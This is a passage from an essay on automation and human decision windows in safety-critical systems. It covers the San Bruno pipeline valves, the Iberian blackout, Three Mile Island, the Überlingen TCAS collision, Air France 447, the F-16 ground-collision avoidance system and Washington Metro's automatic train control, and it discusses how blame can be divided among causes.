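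The fire's duration matters most for houses at a moderate distance. Under the thresholds Rose and colleagues used, a building suffers severe damage when the heat reaching it is 40 kilowatts per square metre, however short the exposure. It can withstand 31.5 kilowatts per square metre for about 15 minutes without burning, and 15.8 for about 30 minutes.

A house receiving 40 kilowatts would therefore be lost however quickly the valves closed. A house receiving 31.5 kilowatts might survive if automatic valves closed within several minutes, but remote valves closing after 20 or 30 minutes would be too late. A house receiving 15.8 kilowatts might just survive with remote valves. None of these houses could be expected to withstand 95 minutes of such heat. These estimates are rough because fire also spreads from house to house, and the gas already between the valves keeps burning after they close.

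Rose and colleagues found that closing valves quickly helps most when the heat has dropped enough for firefighters to start work as soon as they arrive. The American Gas Association (AGA) stressed that this benefit depends on isolating the pipe within ten minutes of the break. Remote valves would not have isolated the pipe that quickly at San Bruno. But Rose and colleagues assumed that firefighters arrive within ten minutes, and at San Bruno they took about 20, so a somewhat later closure could still have helped them.

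PG&E and NTSB investigators disagreed about whether the flames kept rescuers out. *Submission of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2011) used NTSB's own heat study to argue that the deaths and property damage all occurred in the first minutes. It also cited a fire captain's testimony that the flame never impeded the rescue of any survivor. NTSB compared the flame to a blowtorch and wrote that responders could not get into the area. Both accounts could be true if crews reached every survivor but could not fight the fires nearest the pipe. PG&E had an obvious interest in its version, although the captain did not work for the company.

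The NTSB found that the delay in closing the valves at San Bruno increased property damage and the risk to residents and emergency crews. It did not attribute any of the eight deaths to the delay, so the evidence does not support blaming them on missing automation. Faster valves would probably have saved houses, although nobody knows how many.

### The valve rule and the risk of false closures

In 1971, the NTSB recommended standards for quickly shutting down failed gas pipelines. The federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, did not issue a rule until 2022. That rule, *Pipeline Safety* (2022), requires operators of most new or entirely replaced large pipelines to install automatic or remote-control valves, or equivalent technology. An operator can use a hand-operated valve only by showing that the valve can isolate a rupture within 30 minutes and that the other types would be too expensive or impractical,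 according to the National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024).

The rule does not cover pipelines that already existed, such as the one at San Bruno. Hall told California senators on behalf of the NTSB that the version then under discussion would not have helped there (*Testimony of Robert J. Hall*, 2020). Nine of the ten members of the National Academies committee nevertheless opposed a blanket requirement for old pipelines, because the costs and benefits vary widely from site to site. Hand-operated valves remain common, and between 2010 and 2022 crews relied on them alone in 84 percent of the gas pipeline incidents the committee examined in populated or otherwise sensitive areas.

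The main safety argument against automatic valves is that they can close when nothing is wrong. A change in the weather or in routine operations can shift the pressure enough to look like a rupture, and the valve then cuts off gas to customers who need it. In a pipeline carrying liquid, a sudden closure can also send a pressure wave back through the pipe and damage it. A person who checks first can prevent these mistakes, but the National Academies note that the check takes time and that people can also fail to close a valve when they should.

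PG&E made a similar argument in defence of its control room, saying that hasty action could have shut off gas to the whole San Francisco Peninsula, including hospitals. That is a good reason not to shut down everything in a panic, but a weaker argument against automatic valves on either side of the break. Those valves would have isolated about a mile and a half of one line, and two other large pipelines also supplied the Peninsula.

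Newer valves offer a compromise by alerting the control room when the pressure reaches the closing point and letting an operator cancel the closure. This keeps a human on the loop but makes closing the default. If the control room is confused or busy, the likely result is an unnecessary shutdown instead of a longer fire. Whether that is better depends on how often false alarms occur and who loses their gas supply. Rose and colleagues found that automatic and remote valves were worth their cost in the hypothetical worst cases they modelled on new pipelines, but advised companies to judge each site separately. The National Academies found that companies have no standard method for doing so.

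### The Iberian blackout

In the San Bruno pipeline explosion, a person with remote control of the valves could have acted in time to prevent some of the harm. In the Spanish blackout of 28 April 2025, operators had only about a minute to decide what to do.

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by voltage rising too high.

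Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields around its equipment without doing useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage. Lightly loaded power lines produce a surplus, so high voltage is a common problem on sunny days, when local solar panels meet much of the demand and the main lines carry less power. A *shunt reactor* is a large coil that absorbs reactive power, which lowers the voltage.

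Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, switched its shunt reactors by hand. Each reactor is either connected or disconnected, which suits the slow rise and fall in demand over a day. Power stations were supposed to handle faster changes by continuously adjusting how much reactive power they absorbed. Red Eléctrica (2025) defended itself by arguing that the reactors had worked correctly and could not replace the fast control that some power stations had failed to provide.

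In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid swung back and forth in two episodes. The voltage was low during parts of these swings, so the operators disconnected some reactors, which was reasonable at the time. They also calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting power lines, which raised the voltage again. At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

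The voltage then began to climb quickly. Within 57 seconds, a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off several power plants. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:19, 79 seconds after the climb began, Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid. To stop this, the operators would have had to notice the rise, decide that it was not another brief swing, choose which reactors to reconnect and switch them. The panel found that they could not have done so in time, so the timing condition failed.

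Manual switching was one cause among several. The panel concluded that no single factor would have brought down the grid by itself. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the others:

- Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When output fell, they absorbed less, which raised the voltage.
- Several large conventional power stations supplied less voltage control than the rules required.
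- Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 elsewhere in Europe. Some generators had to stay connected only up to 435, which left no safety margin.
- Protective devices at some plants disconnected them below the required voltage, and sometimes instantly.
- Small rooftop solar systems, which the grid operators could neither see nor control, also switched themselves off.
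- The earlier swings, and the steps taken to calm them, left the grid in a weaker state.

The protective devices acted without human approval. Each was meant to protect its own plant, but together they helped bring down the grid. The blackout therefore involved harm from delegating action to machines as well as harm from manual control. Faster machines are part of the proposed solution, although they also contributed to the blackout.

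The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. Its simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the disconnected reactors were one such reserve. Automatic switching might therefore have prevented the blackout, but the simulations do not prove it. An automatic controller could also have disconnected the reactors when the voltage was low, as the operators did, and would then have had to reconnect them within a minute.

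Another delay was administrative. According to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a UK Energy Research Centre commentary, Red Eléctrica had already identified the problem with wind and solar plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new requirements. That wait may have mattered as much as the manual switches, but automating the reactors would not have shortened it.

### Three Mile Island

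At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically and on time, but the operators then cut it back. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny, describes the sequence.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened. Within eight seconds the reactor shut itself down, although its fuel kept giving off heat. The relief valve should have closed a few seconds later but stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and injected around 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Roughly two and a half minutes after that, the operators shut down one pump and reduced the other's flow to less than 100 gallons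 a minute. Nobody closed off the leak until two hours and 22 minutes after it began. By then the reactor core was severely damaged, and later examinations found that about half of it had melted.

The operators believed there was too much water in the system because the level was rising fast in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam above the water to keep the pressure steady. They had been trained never to let it fill completely, or "go solid", because without the steam they could lose control of the pressure and damage the system. They therefore reduced the flow.

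The leak at the top of the pressuriser drew water up into the tank, so the level there rose while the system as a whole was losing water. In most situations, a rising level would have meant that the system was filling up. No instrument showed the water level around the core. A light on the control panel indicated only that the relief valve's electric power had gone off, but it suggested that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes.

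The operators should have recognized from the falling pressure that they had a leak, as the commission pointed out. But it also found that poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room had made errors likely. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with a similar reactor, which escaped serious damage because it was running at low power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned colleagues that the outcome could be much worse at full power. The company did not send clear instructions to Three Mile Island.

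The commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, the accident would have been relatively insignificant. This counterfactual is stronger than those for San Bruno or Spain because the automatic system was installed, had started and was delivering water. The operators had enough time to restore the flow, well over an hour, but they needed a reason to doubt their diagnosis.

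British nuclear inspectors address this kind of mistake with a rule against letting operators disable a safety system that is responding correctly. But it can be hard to know whether the system is responding correctly. If a faulty signal had started the emergency pumps, they could have overfilled the system, as the operators feared, and someone would have needed to stop them. Designers can reduce this conflict by requiring operators to confirm specific conditions, such as adequate pressure and temperature, before they can reduce the flow.

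### Dividing a loss among its causes

An analyst can estimate the harm from waiting by asking how much smaller the loss would have been without the wait. Doing this for every cause and adding up the results counts the same damage more than once. At San Bruno, a sound weld would have saved all 38 of the destroyed homes, and closing the valves faster would have saved some of those same homes.

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953, originally for sharing gains among members of a group. An analyst estimates the loss for every combination of causes, then adds the causes one at a time in every possible order. Each cause's share is the average amount by which it increases the loss. For the bad weld (W) and the delay in closing the valves (D), the delay's share is:

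share(D) = ½ [L(W and D) − L(W)] + ½ [L(D) − L(neither)]

L is the loss when only the causes in brackets are present, where W is the bad weld and D is the delay in closing the valves. With both causes, San Bruno lost 38 homes. Without the bad weld, there would have been no explosion, so L(D) and L(neither) are zero. Only L(W), the number of homes lost even with fast valves, is uncertain. If it is 20, the delay's share is half of the 18 homes that fast valves would have saved, or nine, and the weld's share is the remaining 29. If L(W) is anywhere from 10 to 30, the delay's share ranges from 14 down to four. An analyst should publish that range, since no single figure is well supported.

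The share of deaths caused by the delay needs a separate calculation. If all eight people would have died even with valves that closed quickly, as PG&E's account implies, that share is zero.

The share of nine homes is useful for adding up losses across many accidents without double counting. A company deciding whether to buy a valve should instead count the full 18 homes as the valve's benefit in such an accident, because it cannot choose to fix a bad weld it does not know about. The company must then multiply that benefit by the chance of a rupture and subtract the cost of the valve and its false closures.

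The severe damage at Three Mile Island would have been small if the relief valve had not stuck or if the operators had not reduced the cooling, so each counts for about half of the damage. The poor training, the misleading light and the warning that never arrived help explain why the operators reduced the cooling, so they belong within that half. Counting them as additional causes would understate the importance of the operators' decision.

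The Iberian blackout is much harder to test. An analyst would have to simulate the grid under all 128 possible combinations of manual switching and the six other factors listed above, and the panel simulated only some of them. Its simulations did rule out one popular explanation, a shortage of the heavy spinning generators that help keep a grid stable, because adding more would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. A table of losses can list manual switching only as "contributed, share unknown".

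## Deciding who has authority in the cockpit

Pilots can receive conflicting instructions from a controller on the ground and a computer on board, with less than a minute to choose. Until 2003, international rules left it unclear which to follow. The rules changed after a collision over southern Germany.

### How TCAS separates two aircraft

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer on an airliner that detects nearby aircraft without help from the ground. It transmits radio signals, and the transponders of other aircraft reply with their altitude. The computer uses the replies to calculate where each aircraft is and how many seconds remain until it is closest to the airliner. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, gives the thresholds for flight above 20,000 feet. With 48 seconds left, the computer issues a traffic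 advisory, and the crew should look for the other aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. With 35 seconds left, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an order to climb or descend.

If both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate, ordering one crew to climb and the other to descend. Each crew should react at once and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. Two aircraft that start at the same height and hold that speed for 30 seconds end up about 1,500 feet apart. If they are not separating fast enough, the computers can raise the required speed to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the orders.

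TCAS does not move the controls, so a pilot has to carry out its order. That keeps a human in the loop, but the designers expected crews to obey without debating the order or asking a controller for clearance, and to report the manoeuvre once they had time.

### Thirty-six seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots were approaching each other at right angles near the German town of Überlingen. Both were at 36,000 feet. Zurich controlled that airspace, but only one controller was working while his colleague rested. He was moving between two screens ten feet apart because a late flight needed guidance to another airport. Maintenance had disabled his telephone line and the visual display that would have warned him of a conflict. A German controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and called three times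 without getting through.

| Seconds to collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory. | TCAS issues a traffic advisory. |
| 43 | The controller orders a quick descent to 35,000 feet. | |
| 38 | The instructor pilot calls "Descend!" | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb. The copilot points this out, and a colleague answers that the controller is guiding them down. | TCAS orders a descent. The captain disconnects the autopilot and descends. |
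| 29 | The controller repeats his order. | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent. |
| 19 | The controller reports traffic to the right. | |
| 13 | | The crew reports the descent, but the controller is busy with the other flight. |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb. | |
| 5 | The copilot says again that TCAS is showing a climb. | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

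BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident bureau's final report, records that all 71 people died. According to Flight International, the controller had also told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was at two o'clock, to their right, when the Boeing was ahead to their left, at about ten o'clock. The Boeing's pilots probably saw the Tupolev just before the collision. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* quotes the investigators' finding that someone pushed the control column fully forward about two seconds before the impact.

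The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the computer, and each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they met. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing's initial rate of descent would have taken it roughly 750 feet below, and a climb by the Tupolev would have widened the gap. These rough calculations suggest that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed the same authority, whether the controller or the computer.

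### Why the crews obeyed different orders

The controller told the Tupolev's pilots to descend seven seconds before TCAS issued its order. By the time it did, they had already decided to descend, and the controller soon repeated his instruction. To follow the TCAS display, they would have had to abandon a manoeuvre that a person had just told them to make, at night and with little time to talk.

Their manual also supported what they did, describing carrying out the controller's instructions as "the most important tool" for avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, although a later passage told pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller's instructions conflicted with it. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on American guidance that the investigators considered clear. The FAA's case study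 reports that the investigators concluded both crews had followed the procedures they had learned.

FlightGlobal adds that the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global standards, were ambiguous, so national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The article also reports that the investigators did not question the controller's competence. They most harshly criticized his employer, Skyguide, which had left one person to do a job that needed at least two.

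In January 2001, 17 months before the Überlingen collision, a trainee controller in Japan confused two Japan Airlines flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS gave an instruction to climb, but the captain continued down towards a DC-10 whose crew was following a TCAS instruction to descend. The jets, with 677 people on board, narrowly missed each other, and the 747's last-moment dive injured about 100 people. Japan asked ICAO to act, but the rules had not changed by the time of the Überlingen collision. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, found that the Swiss authorities had also missed chances to learn from two similar near-collisions before Überlingen.

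### The 2003 rule

Three months after the collision, the German investigators recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller disagreed. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly in November 2003. Pilots must now obey a resolution advisory immediately, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gave the risk of hitting the ground as one reason to disobey, according to FlightGlobal.

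The case for this rule holds even if controllers are better than computers at directing aircraft. A controller can see weather, restricted airspace and dozens of flights that TCAS cannot take into account, and should decide while there are minutes to spare. In the last 35 seconds, however, only the two computers have both orders and can keep them compatible. The Zurich controller had no display of the TCAS orders to either crew, and the Boeing's report reached him, if at all, while he was working at the other screen. His picture of the traffic could also be out of date. The investigators recommended radar updates at least every eight seconds, and even that interval is more than a fifth of a 36-second window.

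The investigators added that checking a resolution advisory with the controller would defeat its purpose, because it might not leave enough time to manoeuvre. They also wanted aircraft to send these advisories automatically to controllers' screens. Pilots would still be in charge of the manoeuvre, but controllers would no longer contradict it unknowingly.

### Air France 447

At Überlingen, the computers had reliable data and a simple solution. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when ice blocked its airspeed probes. Its computers lost reliable airspeed data, and the autopilot disconnected. The main source on what followed is the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency.

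The speed on one pilot's display fell from about 275 knots to 60 within moments. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the faulty data, disconnected the autopilot and the automatic control of engine power, and switched to a mode with fewer safeguards against dangerous manoeuvres. The designers had intended this. The aircraft was still flying normally, but the crew had to steer by hand at high altitude, with unreliable speed readings and less protection against their own mistakes.

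The captain was resting, so two copilots had control. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) puts the autopilot's disconnection at 2:10:05 a.m. Eleven seconds later, one copilot correctly said that they had lost their airspeed readings. The other was already pulling the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It hit the ocean four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

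The crew had less time than that to take over successfully, because within about a minute the aircraft left the conditions in which it could fly safely. After that, the pilots had to recognise a stall and then push the nose down while the aircraft was falling, which is harder than keeping a steady aircraft steady.

The investigators could explain most, but not all, of the decision to keep pulling up. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) points to the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to move the nose. If that explanation is right, part of the automation was still giving harmful guidance after the rest had disconnected. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* lists other causes. The crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Airbus and Air France knew about the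 icing and had started to replace the probes, though not yet on this aircraft. The European regulator had decided not to make the replacement compulsory.

The autopilot could not have kept flying safely on false speed readings, but designers could have given it a different default action, such as holding the last steady nose angle and engine power while the crew worked out what had happened. That might have saved the aircraft, since the readings were wrong only temporarily, but this default would have needed protection against turbulence and further sensor failures.

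### What takeover times measure

Most measurements of handoffs come from cars. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies of automated driving, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers took over more slowly when holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster in urgent situations.

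These figures mostly measure how soon a driver does something, such as braking or steering. By that standard, the handoff on flight 447 was fast, because a pilot was moving the controls within seconds. But the crew never gained competent control. The draft scheme for banks by Hsu and colleagues would record that as a separate, second point. A rule that allows ten seconds for a handoff because people usually respond in three may leave them no time to understand the problem.

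Routine use of automation can make this worse. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports an American safety committee's warning that overreliance on autopilots and fading hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes. Pilots with the least practice at flying by hand may therefore have to do it only when the autopilot has failed.

### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

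Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a tight turn because the force drains blood from the brain. They can also become disoriented, or concentrate so hard on a target that they do not notice the ground. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

The US Air Force first tried to prevent these crashes with warnings. It fitted six different systems to the F-16 over the years, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and other pilots heard so many premature warnings that they ignored the systems or switched them off.

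The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovers the jet without the pilot's input. Its software compares the aircraft's position and path with a digital terrain map and continuously calculates whether a standard recovery would still clear the ground. When the last chance to recover is about to pass, arrows converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds. The software then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

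The main design problem was choosing when the system should take control. When engineers asked test pilots to fly at the ground from many angles, the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The engineers therefore set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. A pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so by then, so the lack of a response is strong evidence that something is wrong. At that point, only the computer can still recover the jet.

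Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who blacked out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, flying nearby, repeatedly radioed him to recover but could not move the student's controls. Less than four seconds before impact, the jet rolled upright and climbed.

The system had three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because a system that disrupted combat flying would probably end up like the earlier warnings. According to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for government employees, pilots had resisted giving up control and feared false alarms, but the first life the system saved changed many minds.

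A pilot can also override the system. Allowing this does little harm when the pilot is unconscious, which is when the system is most clearly needed. It is riskier with a disoriented pilot, who may be sure the jet is already climbing and fight a correct recovery.

### Testing and saves

Shapiro reports that tests of the system ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups, with no failures. An Air & Space Forces Magazine item gives 141 hours of flying and a rounded figure of 1,600 recoveries. The tests are good evidence that the recovery works, but weaker evidence of how often the system would interfere when it should not, because a fleet of several hundred jets flies far more than 141 hours in a year.

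The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and the first save followed that November. By July 2020, the system had saved 11 pilots and ten aircraft, according to AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed it with NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin. On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported the latest figure for the F-16, at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, which Lockheed Martin's head in Israel gave at a conference.

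In November 2024, Marine Corps Times' *Could a fighter jet software upgrade have saved this pilot's life* gave a higher number, reporting that the Air Force credited the system with saving 16 aviators. The other three probably flew the F-22, a single-seat fighter, since EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* lists 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The F-22 has a simpler version that pulls up at a preset altitude instead of scanning the terrain.

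Most of these counts come from organisations that built or bought the system, but the case for crediting it with each save is unusually strong. The software acts only when a pilot has less than a second to react, so few of these pilots could have recovered without it. Its makers have not published a comparable count of unnecessary pull-ups. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 ground collisions.

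### What the delay cost

According to Shapiro, a version was fully functional in the early 1990s, long before 2014, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of data about crashes caused by disorientation. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had counted accidents without the flying hours needed to turn them into rates. Once he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because the pilot was incapacitated or reacted too slowly, rather than in combat or through mechanical failure. Gaps in funding and the pilots' reluctance added to the delay.

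The four years between the end of the research flights and the first installations are easier to assess. The system saved 11 pilots in about its first six years, nearly two a year. At that rate, installing it in 2010 would have saved seven or eight more. If the count of 13 is still complete after 12 years, the rate is closer to one a year and the estimate falls to four. Both estimates assume that the Air Force could have equipped the whole fleet at once, but installing the software on 600 jets took until 2016.

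During those four years, the Air Force still had to test the version meant for ordinary squadrons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System* reports that operational testing ended only in the summer before installation began, so some of the delay went into checking for harm that a faulty system could cause. Skipping those checks could also have killed pilots, and nobody has estimated how many.

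Counting every F-16 that hit the ground between 2010 and 2014 would exaggerate the harm caused by the delay, because older F-16s needed new hardware that was not due until 2020. The first installations were on the Block 40 and Block 50 versions, which have digital flight computers. Earlier versions had analogue ones, and Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the laboratory, told the magazine that "there was no software to modify".

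The two best-known deaths from that period may have resulted from the delay, but this has not been established. Matthew LaCourse crashed into the Gulf of Mexico in November 2014 after becoming disoriented, and Captain William Dubois hit the ground in the Middle East that December. A pilot whom the system had saved knew both men and wrote that it might have prevented their deaths. But the magazine does not give the version of either jet, and installation had started only weeks earlier.

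A 2001 crash is more clearly outside the four-year period but could be attributed to the longer delay. It killed Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and Judson Brohmer, a photographer. According to Air Force Reserve Command, a later commander of George's squadron said the system could have saved them but their jet did not have it. To attribute the deaths to halting the programme in the 1990s, an analyst would need to know that the Air Force could have fitted the system to that jet by 2001.

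The US Navy waited longer to adopt the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In June 2022, Lieutenant Richard Bullock apparently blacked out in a Super Hornet at about 7,300 feet and crashed in California. Billie Flynn, a former Lockheed Martin test pilot quoted in Marine Corps Times, was certain that Auto GCAS would have saved Bullock. He said pilots usually need 45 to 60 seconds to recover useful consciousness, far longer than Bullock had. An Air Force pilot who read the investigation agreed. The Navy would not say why its Super Hornets lacked the system.

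The Navy has since been more open about the overall harm from going without this technology. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) quotes budget documents stating that it "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over the past two decades". In November 2025 the Navy was still seeking a contractor to adapt the Super Hornet's map and flight computers, so it could not necessarily have copied the Air Force's software at any time. The harm came from a decision not to develop a Navy version sooner. In 2026, Aviation Week reported that installation was about to begin.

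Older Hornets are getting a related system, ATAWS, in 2026. It takes control only after the pilot has missed every visual and audible warning, according to *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026). Testers used 16 flights to check that it would not react needlessly over desert and mountains.

### Authority that changes with the time left

TCAS and Auto GCAS both give the machine more authority as the person's decision window closes.

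| Time left | What the machine does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| More than 48 seconds to closest approach | TCAS tracks other aircraft | Controller and pilots |
| 48 seconds | TCAS warns the crew | Controller and pilots |
| 35 seconds | TCAS orders a climb or descent | TCAS; the pilot must normally obey |
| Under a second for a pilot to avoid the ground | Auto GCAS flies the recovery | Auto GCAS; the pilot can override |

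This arrangement avoids a permanent choice between human and machine control. Pilots keep full freedom for nearly the whole flight, and the machine acts only when the pilot would otherwise make no decision. Pilots lose very little by accepting the system, which helps explain why Auto GCAS succeeded where more intrusive warnings had failed.

It works because a simple emergency action is still effective at the last moment. For a jet about to hit the ground, that action is almost always to pull up. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that an automatic pull-up could still cause a collision with another aircraft, so the laboratory has been developing a combined system that checks for both dangers. A gas pipeline is different because the fire does damage from the first minute, and a valve that closed only after the operator had run out of time would prevent little of that damage.

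The machine also needs trustworthy data. Flight 447's autopilot lacked it, and in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software acting on a faulty sensor pushed the nose down. Giving such a machine more authority as time runs out would leave the crew less able to correct its errors when that is most urgent.

Garmin's Autoland, a system that lands small aircraft, takes over when the pilot is incapacitated rather than when a crash is seconds away. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start automatically, for example after a long emergency descent caused by low cabin pressure. The Air Current reports that Autoland made its first real emergency landing on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, knew of only that one real activation.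 One successful landing is too few to estimate how often the system would fail, or how often it would take over from a pilot who could still fly.

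## Finding out why automation was switched off on trains and cars

The Navy jets that crashed without Auto GCAS never had it, but the Washington Metro, a Spanish express train and an Uber test car had automation that people had switched off. To judge the harm from switching it off, an analyst has to know which system was involved, because a modern train or car has several automatic systems that do different jobs.

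### Driving a train and protecting it

Washington's Metro opened in 1976 with trains designed to drive themselves. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes the three systems that control them. *Automatic train operation* (ATO) accelerates the train, holds its speed and stops it at the platform. *Automatic train protection* (ATP) keeps trains apart by sending each one a maximum speed, which drops to zero if another train is too close ahead. A third system manages routes and timetables.

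An operator can turn ATO off and drive by hand, and ATP will still brake the train if it goes too fast. Turning ATP off as well removes all automatic protection, and Metro's rules allow it only as a last resort.

### The 2009 collision

On the afternoon of 22 June 2009, a Red Line train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train.

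ATP locates trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends an electrical signal through a section of rail to a receiver at the other end. When a train enters the section, its wheels divert the signal away from the receiver, and the system marks the section as occupied. Near Fort Totten, faulty electronics produced a stray signal that the receiver registered as the transmitter's, so the system marked the section as vacant while a train was standing on it.

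The train behind was under automatic control. After stopping briefly, it received a command to go 55 mph. A curve and a fence hid the stopped train ahead. The operator pressed the emergency brake, but the NTSB concluded that she did not have enough time to stop once the other train came fully into view.

The circuit had missed almost every train in the five days since a crew replaced one of its components. Most trains were moving fast enough to roll into the next section, where the system could detect them again. The control centre's computer raised alarms, but it produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week across the network and cleared them without waiting for anyone to acknowledge them.

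After the collision, the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs the Metro, had operators drive every train by hand. But ATP, the system that had failed, stayed on, and it would have sent a train driven by hand the same false command to go at 55 mph. The stopped train was already in manual mode, against the rules, because its operator distrusted the automatic station stops.

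Driving by hand may still have offered some protection. The operator of the stopped train had slowed to about 25 mph where the system allowed 45, because he knew there was a train ahead. An operator driving the next train by hand might have been as careful. The NTSB also cited research showing that people tend to miss the failures of a system that has nearly always worked. But it did not find that manual driving would have prevented the collision. Repairing the circuits was the more direct remedy, and later tests found similar stray signals in 208 of them, eight of which needed correction.

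WMATA had known about this kind of failure for years. After two near-collisions in 2005, it developed a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed was familiar with it. The NTSB found that using the test after the work near Fort Totten would have exposed the fault.

### What happened when automatic driving came back

Automatic driving returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024 and to the whole network on 15 June 2025, according to *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* (Vantuono, 2025). WMATA had tried it briefly on the Red Line in 2015. Greater Greater Washington, a local news site, reported that the long gap had made the return harder. Many operators with experience of automatic driving had moved on, and the departments that maintained the signals were short of staff.

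Some of the 15-year delay was justified. DCist reported that during tests, some trains received commands to exceed the speed limit and others passed through stations at full speed. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which oversees the network, warned of a possible catastrophe.

The table compares the two ways of running trains. The journey times and costs come from WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026), and the station overruns from WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025).

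| | Mainly by hand | Mainly automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Average passenger journey | 25 minutes | 23.5 minutes |
| Operating cost per mile | $13.25 | $12.38 |
| Station overruns, 1 January to 29 October | 111 (in 2024) | 538 (in 2025) |

The faster journeys were only partly due to automatic driving. WMATA raised speed limits at the same time, from 55 mph to as much as 75 mph on some stretches, which would also have made trains driven by hand faster.

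A station overrun happens when a train goes past its stopping point and cannot open its doors at the platform. WMSC (2026) points out that the train could hit people working on the track beyond the platform, and that passengers might be unable to get out in an emergency.

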